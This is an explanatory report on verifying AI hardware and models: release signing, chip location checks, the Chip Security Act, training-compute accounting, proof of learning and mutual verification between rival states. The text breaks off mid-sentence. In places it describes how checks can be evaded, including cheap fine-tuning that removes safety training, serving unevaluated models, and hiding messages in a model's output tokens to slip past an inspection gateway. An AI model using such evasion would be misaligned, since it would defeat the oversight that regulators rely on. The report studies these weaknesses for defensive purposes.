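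The result usually looks like a signature by one person. This keeps the signers' names out of the public record, but unlike two ordinary signatures, it doesn't show an investigator which two of them approved a bad release.

The assumption that signers fail independently matters more than the choice of signing scheme. The same fake email could fool two signers, and a state that has placed one worker at T may place another. A second approver who always clicks "yes" adds delay but no protection. An approver also cannot find a hidden change by reading billions of weights, so a useful check would compare the manifest's digest with the digest from an attested training run and confirm that the recorded tests used the same file.

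### What a dishonest insider can still do

Most defences against impostors fail against an insider with valid credentials, because she doesn't need to impersonate anyone, though some make it easier to identify her afterwards.

| Defence | Against a dishonest insider with valid credentials | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| In-person proofing | Fails, but T knows whom to accuse | Travel, and stored biometrics that staff can't replace after a leak |
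| Hardware security key | Fails, because she holds it | Replacing lost keys safely |
| Keyless signing | Fails, because she can get a genuine certificate | Dependence on the login provider and Sigstore |
| Public log | Does not stop her, but preserves the evidence | Someone has to monitor it |
| Pinning a version | Fails if she altered it before users pinned it | Delayed fixes |
| Two-person or threshold approval | Works if the other approver is honest and checks | Delay, and releases blocked by absences |

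T can detect a stolen account quickly by monitoring the log. A program could compare every new entry under T's accounts with an internal list of approved releases and raise an alarm for any that isn't on the list. If the insider also controls the list, she can add her release to both the log and the list, so someone who can't sign releases should maintain the list.

Two approvers who report to the same dishonest manager are not independent either. The server-diversion case allegedly involved both a manager and a co-founder. For T's most important releases, one approver could work for an outside company that loses nothing if the release is late.

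### Keeping staff names out of public records

If a public log ties a named engineer to every release, thieves and foreign intelligence services can use it to choose whom to target. If the log contains her email address, T can't remove the address when she leaves, because nobody can delete an entry without being noticed. The FBI reports that North Korean workers have threatened Americans with violence to make them keep helping, which is a reason not to publish a list of the few people who can release a valuable model.

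The simplest solution is a shared name such as "T release team", with a private record of who used it. An outsider then has to trust T's record, and T could change it after a scandal. T could prevent this by publishing a digest with each signature:

pseudonym = H(name, role, random value)

T would keep the name and the random value and reveal them to a court if necessary. The court could then check that T had not substituted another name since the release. But T could have entered a false name at the start, so an outside identity provider should check the engineer's documents and sign the pseudonym. That provider would then hold a list of names worth stealing, and a government could order it to hand over the list.

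Pseudonyms also create a problem for two-person approval, because one engineer could approve the same release under two of them. To prevent this, the identity provider can certify one secret for each person, and every approval then includes a value computed from that secret and the release:

tag = H(personal secret, release number)

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the tag comes from a certified secret without revealing the secret or the person's name. If one person approves a release twice, the two tags are identical and the verifier rejects the second. The same person's tags for different releases look unrelated, so outsiders can't use the log to link an engineer's approvals. The method works only if the provider never gives anyone two secrets, which again depends on how well it checks identities.

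## Can attestation show where a chip is and who holds it?

Team T also claims that its 64 accelerators were at facility F and belonged to T. An attestation report doesn't include a location or an owner, but a verifier can time the answer to a challenge to work out the maximum distance to the key. Evidence of ownership has to come from sales records and customer checks. In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring some mix of these methods for exported AI chips.

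### Timing the answer

The method needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known position. Suppose F is in Singapore and a landmark stands in the same city:

1. The landmark sends accelerator 17 a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The accelerator signs the nonce with its attestation key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock, then checks the signature and the certificates behind it.

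Because nobody can predict the nonce, a distant chip can't send its answer early. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

distance ≤ 200 km/ms × (round-trip time ÷ 2)

If the round trip takes 12 milliseconds, the responder is at most 6 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,200 km from the landmark in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 km away, so this answer did not come from China.

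An owner can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer over fibre, and any added delay makes it look farther away. A relay in Singapore doesn't help, because it has to forward the nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the reply.

Chips that have not been moved often answer slowly too, because network traffic takes detours and queues at busy equipment. If accelerator 17 took 30 milliseconds to answer, the bound would be 3,000 km, which is correct but no longer excludes China. A slow answer therefore establishes very little, and it does not show that someone has moved the chip. Every reading gives a valid bound, so the landmark can repeat the challenge and keep the shortest time, which gives the tightest bound.

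The figure of 200 km per millisecond is an assumption. Radio and laser signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier might allow for a private radio or laser link.

| Round trip | Limit over fibre | Limit through air |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km |
| 19 ms | 1,900 km | 2,850 km |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |

Precision matters most near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark in Hanoi would need to receive a chip's reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip was still in Vietnam.

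The time a chip takes to sign also increases the distance bound. If signing took 50 milliseconds, it would add 5,000 km. The landmark could subtract those 50 milliseconds, but then a thief who had copied the key to a faster computer could use the time saved to answer from further away.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares this method with GPS. GPS is much more precise, but faking a GPS signal is easier than producing a faster response. The institute considers this method precise enough for export controls, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in.

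An Internet address is weaker evidence than either. In October 2026 the security company Lava reported 32 Nvidia B300 GPUs at addresses that databases place in China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava warned that the hardware might be elsewhere, with its owner routing traffic through China, and that the finding did not establish a violation. The Tom's Hardware headline *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* was more definite than that evidence allows.

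### The key may be in one place and the chip in another

The landmark measures the distance to whatever holds the signing key, which is normally the chip. If a smuggler extracts the key from accelerator 17 and copies it to an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer will respond within 12 milliseconds while the accelerator runs in Shenzhen.

For now, location checks depend on the key staying in the chip. Tee and Happel designed their GPU fingerprints to remove this dependence, but no one has tested them against a serious attacker.

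That may still be enough to discourage large-scale smuggling. Every accelerator has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for each one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would deter large data-centre projects, where a smuggler would have to disguise thousands of chips. The foundation supports the legislation. Its argument is weaker for a buyer who wants a few dozen chips.

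### What registries and customer checks add

A location result is useful only if the verifier knows where the chip is supposed to be. A result placing a chip within 1,200 km of Singapore is suspicious if its owner registered it in Frankfurt, but not if the owner registered it at a site within that radius.

A chip registry records where each chip is supposed to be. It extends the table that matches keys to serial numbers, adding each chip's current owner, declared site and date of last response. IAPS recommends a central registry alongside delay-based checks. Somebody has to report sales to keep the registry current. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) suggested that BIS, the US export-control agency, could require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership.

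Suppose T sells accelerator 17 to a company in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore. The timing check may not detect the move, since both cities are well inside the bound. The registry shows the new holder if T reports the sale, but still lists T if T and the buyer both keep quiet. In that case, only an inspection at F would reveal that the chip is gone.

A registry entry can also be accurate and still name a front company. Know-your-customer checks examine who owns and controls a buyer. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, another IAPS report, describes software that searches company filings for links to restricted firms. She also recommends comparing the buyer's stated use of the chips with its normal business. The seller that noticed that no one from the Thai firm appeared in English's emails was doing a simple check of this kind by hand.

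Avellar notes that such a check works before export but can't monitor a chip afterwards. It also has trouble with layered ownership. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS, a US non-profit that studies illicit networks, identified three main routes into China: purchases by research institutions, shipments through other Asian countries, and nested shell companies, the largest category.

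### When a chip does not answer

Instead of faking the chip's location, a smuggler can disconnect it from the Internet. The landmark then receives no response, just as it would if the chip were in storage, broken or running in a data centre that its owner deliberately keeps offline. Avellar points out that delay-based checks reveal little during shipping and warehousing, before anyone has switched the chip on.

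Suppose, for illustration, that exporters have sold a million chips abroad and smugglers have diverted and disconnected 10,000 of them. If 5% of the other 990,000 fail to respond in a given month for innocent reasons, the landmark receives no response from 49,500 legitimate chips and 10,000 diverted ones. Only about one in six of the unresponsive chips has been diverted.

Longer silence is stronger evidence of diversion. If only 0.5% of honest chips (4,950) stay silent for six months, about two-thirds of the chips silent that long are diverted. Owners could help the verifier rule out more honest chips by reporting storage and repairs to the registry. The verifier could then ask the owner of any remaining chip to reconnect it or show it to an inspector.

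Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted. A tracker works while the chips are switched off, but it is attached to the box or server rather than the chip, so a smuggler who finds it can leave it behind.

### How the methods compare

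*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and the timed challenge ("ping-based location verification" in the study).

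In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the results. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and the timed challenge met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

To compare costs, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips physical inspections and timed challenges would each detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed challenges in any scenario. The simulations make this ranking robust only within the range of assumptions the researchers chose.

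The ranking is plausible because the timed challenge has mostly fixed costs, while an inspector costs money on every visit. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, which would be under a dollar per chip if spread over a million chips. But the timed challenge produces mainly leads, and investigating them costs extra.

Feldgoise says the timed challenge has serious limitations and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling it would deter. The CSET team recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the four criteria and supplement it with physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

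Avellar proposes a similar arrangement, with timed challenges first and video or on-site inspections if something looks wrong. She is more willing than CSET to use video because it costs less, but warns that an owner could stage the scene or generate a false feed with AI. The Supermicro-linked case gives some support to CSET's stricter view, since the auditor allegedly received photos and videos of dummy servers. Video is safer if the inspector directs the camera and the chips must also answer a signed challenge.

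BIS's limited staff and old technology constrain both proposals. Avellar therefore wants exporters or independent auditors to do much of the work. BIS would have to accredit the auditors, but it has no system for doing so.

### How many chips are there to find?

Tavenner cites "one estimate", without naming its author, that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. In the interview, Feldgoise mentions statistical models by CNAS and Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. He compares smuggling to an iceberg, because the totals depend on how much goes undetected.

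Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had sent China between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. This unit measures computing power, so a newer chip counts as more than one. Epoch's median may therefore be compatible with the figure of 450,000 chips, but the two can't be added or subtracted because their units differ.

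Nvidia disputes that smuggling is a significant problem. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the diversion in recent court cases was less than half of one per cent and called smuggling "a nonfactor". But court cases include only the diversion that investigators have caught, so the total is at least that large. The cases and news reports that Epoch collected add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the computing power that China obtained legally or made itself. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description of the diverted chips as a drop in the ocean of China's own computing power.

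### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has built its own version of the timed challenge. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as an optional program that data-centre operators would install. The program uses the GPU's confidential-computing features and measures communication delays to servers that Nvidia runs. The company presented it mainly as a way for operators to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs. Nvidia planned to support Blackwell chips first and was looking at ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

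A smuggler won't install an optional program. In late 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some customers. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the company will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The software can track where processors are for US government audits.

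The requirement affects customers that Nvidia knows about and can threaten to stop supplying. It is less useful against buyers who get servers through several resellers, as many smugglers do. Nvidia also runs the landmarks, so an outside auditor would want access to the raw timings and to a landmark that somebody else controls.

### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group led by Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version of the bill on 15 May 2025, according to U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

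Huizenga then offered the text as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo or another country that Commerce names. Commerce may choose among:

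- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based location checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other mechanism or combination that gives significant confidence

"Attestation" here means a company's formal statement, not a signature made by a chip. An exporter could comply with the law without cryptographic evidence if Commerce accepted audits or company statements. This flexibility helps data centres that stay offline for security, because a landmark can't reach their chips.

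The amendment also lets Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and demand that information from companies involved in the chip's manufacture, sale or transfer. The record would in effect be a chip registry. Commerce could decide whether companies must tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Companies would have reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

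| Step | Deadline in the June text | If the bill becomes law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule and requirement for chips | One year | December 2027 |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 2028 |
| Requirement to use any that Commerce selects | Up to two years after the review | By December 2030 |

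The deadlines in the Chip Security Act have grown since it was introduced. PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, gives 180 days for the location requirement in the original bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the current deadlines are too long and that inspections should be random or at very short notice. She says she has no legal expertise, but she is right that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. An owner who knows the date can move chips or set up dummies beforehand.

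The committee's March text, as she quotes it, required the mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it only as far as Commerce's own recommendations to Congress support it, which gives the department more room to do little.

The requirement also has a gap for chips already abroad. It applies when a chip is exported or changes hands in one of the listed ways, so T's 64 accelerators could apparently stay at F without a mechanism until T moved or sold them. Commerce could still enter them in its record.

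The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws, expects the bill to cost Commerce $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Its *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) bases this on ten extra employees to write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. In the example above, 49,500 legitimately held chips stopped reporting in one month, or nearly 5,000 for each of these employees, so Commerce would have to leave most follow-up to companies.

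The budget office also expects the cost of supplying information to stay below $214 million a year for companies that need no export licence. This estimate excludes the cost of the chip security mechanisms, because US budget rules don't count licence conditions as mandates.

### Progress in the defence bill

The sponsors want to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US military policy. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported a plan to include it in a package of amendments to the Senate's version, along with two other bills on China's access to chips. The House passed a version without comparable provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

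Support grew in November, when lawmakers questioned Nvidia's dealings with the Singapore company Megaspeed. Megaspeed had reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia processors, and El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) says investigators suspected that some had gone to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries backed the Senate's chip provisions, and that the Trump administration had discussed them with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

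In early December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include all three bills in the final package. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little. But Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, so the wording and deadlines could still differ from the June amendment. The defence bill has passed every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act is likely to become law.

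### Can companies build it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says that in private Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review.

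Foster supports the bill and says Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. The two statements also differ in scope, since the association represents many chip companies, and one of them may be able to do what others can't. Still, Nvidia's decision to make its location software compulsory for some customers supports Foster's claim that the company can build such a system.

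The "untested" objection is stronger. Nobody has shown that a working program can check millions of chips in dozens of countries without overwhelming investigators with false alarms, or that it can resist an owner who has a reason to defeat it. Whether it can do these things also matters legally, because the June text requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law.

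Whether location checks could also benefit trade is disputed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which covers these checks alongside other chip-based controls, argues that honest owners could use location evidence to show that they have not diverted their chips. Governments might then need fewer broad export bans. The June text calls for Commerce to consider relaxing export restrictions in this way, and allows it to waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on US competitiveness.

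### Backdoors, privacy and remote customers

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States secret access to chips. TRT World reports that Nvidia firmly denies that they could. The timed challenge needs no such access, since the chip only has to sign a random number. Nvidia's denial would be easier to check if customers could inspect the program and it could not run commands or stop the chip.

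Supporters also point out that the June text of the bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, physical changes to the hardware, a feature that disables a chip outside an approved area, or anything that meaningfully weakens its security. This restricts how Commerce can read this law, but it does not limit the department's other powers or stop a company from adding such features. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips will preserve global trust in US technology, and foreign buyers have reason to ask too.

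The privacy objection is that a government could use location records to track customers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The system could work that way, but the June text also lets Commerce build a record of where every covered chip is and who uses it. A landmark could reveal less by reporting only whether a chip is inside its approved region and keeping the precise timings private.

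Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip over the Internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might serve a US company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is correct and also applies to T. All 64 accelerators could respond from F within 12 milliseconds while a customer in Beijing used every one of them.

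Supporters can reply that location checks are meant to catch diverted hardware and that remote use needs its own rules. Kasanmascheff explains that a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator may also need a licence to start such a service with chips it already has. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let Commerce regulate the rental of computing power itself. To enforce either measure, the authorities would need cloud companies to check who their customers are, including who owns any front companies.

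## Can attestation show a regulator or a rival state what was computed?

A location check doesn't show what a chip is computing. Governments may want evidence of that for three purposes, each with a different claimant and verifier.

| Purpose | Claimant | Verifier | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a deployed model is the one evaluators tested | Developer or hosting company | Regulator or safety institute | Model digests from the evaluation and from the servers in use |
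| Check a report of training compute | Developer | Regulator | Chip-hours, operation counts and training records |
| Verify an agreement between states | A state, for itself and its companies | Rival state or international inspectorate | All of the above, plus evidence that no chips are hidden |

### Matching a deployed model to its evaluation

The evaluator records the digest of the weights it tested, and the regulator compares that digest with the one in the servers' attestations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how the evaluation can also stay confidential. The developer sends encrypted weights and the evaluator sends encrypted test questions to protected hardware, which decrypts them only for a program that both have inspected. Neither sees the other's material, and the program may output only "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security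 Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. If someone did this after a model's evaluation, the digest of its weights would change, so the regulator would notice.

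The developer could still attest a few servers running the tested model and send most customers to servers running a different one. To catch this, the regulator could pose as an ordinary customer and request an attestation tied to the reply. The regulator would also need a record of any filters outside the weights, because the developer can switch those off without changing the model's digest.

### Checking a report of training compute

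The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest the presumption. To estimate the total, a regulator needs four numbers:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

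10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

This is just over the threshold. If the developer claimed 25% utilisation, the estimate would fall to about 6.5 × 10^24, and the model would appear to be below the threshold. The regulator therefore needs to measure utilisation, even if it has perfect evidence of the number of chips.

At the same speed and utilisation, team T's 64 accelerators would need more than 12 years to reach 10^25 operations. If T had really used several hundred chips at another site, the actual computation would be several times the amount in its signed claim.

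An ordinary GPU attestation does not count operations. The H100 has performance counters that track them, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that these were made for debugging and that firmware can access them. They could help a regulator check a cooperative company but are weak evidence against an owner who tampers with them. A regulator can also use cloud companies' billing records and electricity meters. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

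A correct count for one run can also mislead. A developer could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays under the threshold. The regulator would have to know about both runs to see where the smaller model's abilities came from.

### What is ready to use

Ansari's paper rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The ratings are his own judgements, based on published work rather than tests or a survey of experts. Four of the mechanisms are most directly relevant to showing what a chip computed or limiting what it can compute.

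| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Near-term with commercial hardware; R&D needed to withstand a state | Deployed for cloud customers |
| Proof of learning | Requires R&D | Research methods, with no production system for the largest training runs |
| Chip licensing | Requires R&D if the chip enforces it | Designed, with a commercial precedent for locking features |
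| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Requires R&D | Designed only |

Ansari's entry for remote attestation also covers licensing, but the two are better treated separately because attestation reports a machine's state, while a licence can stop the machine from working. The entry's "near-term" label is too cautious for attestation alone, which Nvidia already sells and the UK institute has piloted.

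Ansari also says that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support workloads that use several GPUs, citing *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025). Nvidia's protected modes now cover eight GPUs in one server, so that limit is out of date. His broader conclusion still holds, because a large training run uses many servers and their owner may be able to attack them.

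Proof of learning is a way to check a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the order of the training data. The verifier picks some intervals at random, starts from the saved weights *W*ₜ, repeats the next *k* steps and compares the results:

distance(repeated *W*ₜ₊ₖ, claimed *W*ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ tolerance

The tolerance allows for small differences between runs, but a forger who hasn't done the claimed training could also exploit it to invent weights that pass. Baker and colleagues say verifiers need further tests to catch such forgeries, and Ansari notes that current schemes are not provably secure.

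The amount of recomputation could be manageable. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^25 operations takes 10^23 operations, which 100 of the chips in the example could do in about 29 days. If the forger had invented 3% of the intervals, a verifier who checked 100 intervals would pick at least one invented interval about 95% of the time.

Proof of learning is better at showing that a developer did the training it reported than at showing that it did no other training. A developer trying to appear below a compute limit could present a half-trained model as the starting point and leave out the earlier training. The verifier therefore has to trace the weights back to a random initialization or to another model with a verified history.

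With chip licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid permission signed by an authority:

licence = Sign(*sk*, [chip identity, allowed operations, expiry])

The chip checks the signature with a built-in public key and subtracts its work from the allowance. It can do this offline. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal performance. He compares it with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features.

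Another design, which nobody has built, would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each able to block part of the chip's logic. At just under 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would together take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for protection against physical attacks.

An allowance for each chip does not limit the size of a model. In the earlier example, each chip performs about 10^21 operations in 30 days, so 10,000 chips with licences for that amount could together complete a run of 10^25 operations. To enforce a limit on one model, the authority would have to know which chips were working together.

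Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are meant to solve this problem. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, that would monitor the instructions and data going in and out. Processors in different enclosures could combine their records into one signed statement, such as "this model took fewer than *X* operations", without revealing the weights. If someone opened the enclosure, it would erase its keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

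Ansari's rating of FlexHEG matches what its designers say. They are confident that some version is feasible, but warn that early versions may be less secure and that strong physical protection and good verification methods could take several years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the hardware "conceptual" and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel to reduce risk sooner. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes these mechanisms as already at the prototype stage, but the works it cites for this are mainly proposals and designs, which are not good evidence that a working FlexHEG exists.

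Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work had begun in April 2026, wide deployment would come between late 2031 and 2034. He suggests that by 2032 to 2036, chip production may have spread to so many countries that governments can no longer insist on such features. The dates are speculative, but they explain why he wants R&D to start before any treaty exists.

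### Chips that nobody declared

All four mechanisms have the same gap. The verifier learns only about machines that it knows of and that carry the required equipment or answer its questions. Suppose a company reports 10,000 chips honestly but keeps another 1,000 in an unregistered building. With the same speed and utilisation, the hidden chips need 300 days to do the work of the original run:

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 25,920,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

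Every declared chip could pass every check during those 300 days. Even a flawless attestation system would not alert the regulator to the other run.

A register of chips has to be very accurate to expose a hidden group of 1,000. If manufacturers have made a million chips, that group is 0.1% of them. A 1% error in the register would leave 10,000 chips unaccounted for, enough to reach the threshold in a month. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than 600 times the computing power of the hidden group in this example.

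The hidden chips don't all have to be in one place either. Ansari cites work showing that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary Internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest centralised runs.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations, as one proposal cited by Ansari recommends, would make small groups of chips less of a concern, since 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to reach it. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a hidden run of 10^25 operations will produce a more capable model each year. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips for several months. A group of 1,000 chips could fall outside that scope and still cross the EU threshold.

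Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks:

- confirm that the declared computations happened as described
- confirm that they followed the rules
- rule out secret computations on declared chips
- rule out secret groups of chips

A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest part of verification, so improving attestation adds little if the state can easily keep chips hidden.

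To detect secret work on declared chips, inspectors could compare electricity use and network traffic with the declared workload. In cooperative tests, software has identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, but Ansari found no systematic tests against owners who try to disguise the training. To find secret groups of chips, inspectors would need to track chips from the factory and look for heat or power use at undeclared sites. They would also depend on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with relatively little preparation, though their success would depend on how many people knew of the violation and how loyal those people were.

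### Why a rival may reject the root of trust

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit large training runs, and Chinese inspectors receive valid attestations from Nvidia chips in an American data centre. Every certificate leads back to a key held by an American company. The US government could order the company to certify keys that are not inside any chip, then use those keys to sign false reports that the machines are idle while the real chips continue training.

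The risk is different when American inspectors use the same system in China. Nvidia could revoke the certificates of Chinese-owned chips and make an honest operator appear to have broken the agreement. Chinese officials might also fear a hidden function that copies data or stops the chips. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about secret access. Huawei has announced its own form of confidential computing, and the American side would have the same doubts about Chinese chips.

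Such suspicion has some basis. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A flaw in a chip could be harder to find than one in a published standard, and may be impossible to repair after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

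### Ways to share trust

A published design lets both states look for backdoors. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source security chip designs, could be a starting point. Aarne and Petrie suggest that experts from each side make the other justify every design choice, or that the two sides design a new chip together. But the states also have to check that the factory made the chip they approved. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites an Oxford survey that concluded that no single method of checking chip design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

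Joint inspection of the factory would help. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, staff from each bloc, independent testing and a detailed physical examination of about one finished device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices in a large production run had a secret flaw, the chance of selecting at least one would be:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

With only 100 flawed devices, the chance that sampling would find one would be less than 10%. A state that wanted to run a large secret training programme would need many compromised chips, but one might be enough to steal a protected model. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing large-scale secret training than model theft.

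Another option is to use several independent roots of trust. Each bloc would make its own guarantee processor, and the AI chip's data would pass through both. A false report would then require both processors to be compromised. But if the chip shuts down whenever the processors disagree, either bloc can stop it by making its own processor give the wrong answer. A disagreement could trigger an inspection instead. Neither bloc could then stop the chip this way, but the chip would keep running in the meantime.

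Two processors also need an enclosure that both sides trust, or one side could tamper with the connection between the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They give a rise in overhead from 5% to 10% as an example of an acceptable increase, not as a measurement.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem by putting the verification equipment outside the AI chips. Their proposed gateway would work as follows:

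1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway standardises the timing of messages and replaces technical details that could hide a code. Both states contribute to any random numbers it uses, so neither can choose them.
3. A processor trusted by the inspectors hashes the contents and sends them only the hashes.
4. A passive optical splitter gives the data centre's owner a copy of that signal, so the owner can check that nothing else is leaving.
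5. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes. The owner has to provide the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation without showing the data to the inspectors.

Neither state has to trust a processor made by the other, and the owner keeps the weights secret. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The main weakness is that a language model's replies can contain a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, a word or piece of a word, without the repeated computation exposing it. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could therefore leak:

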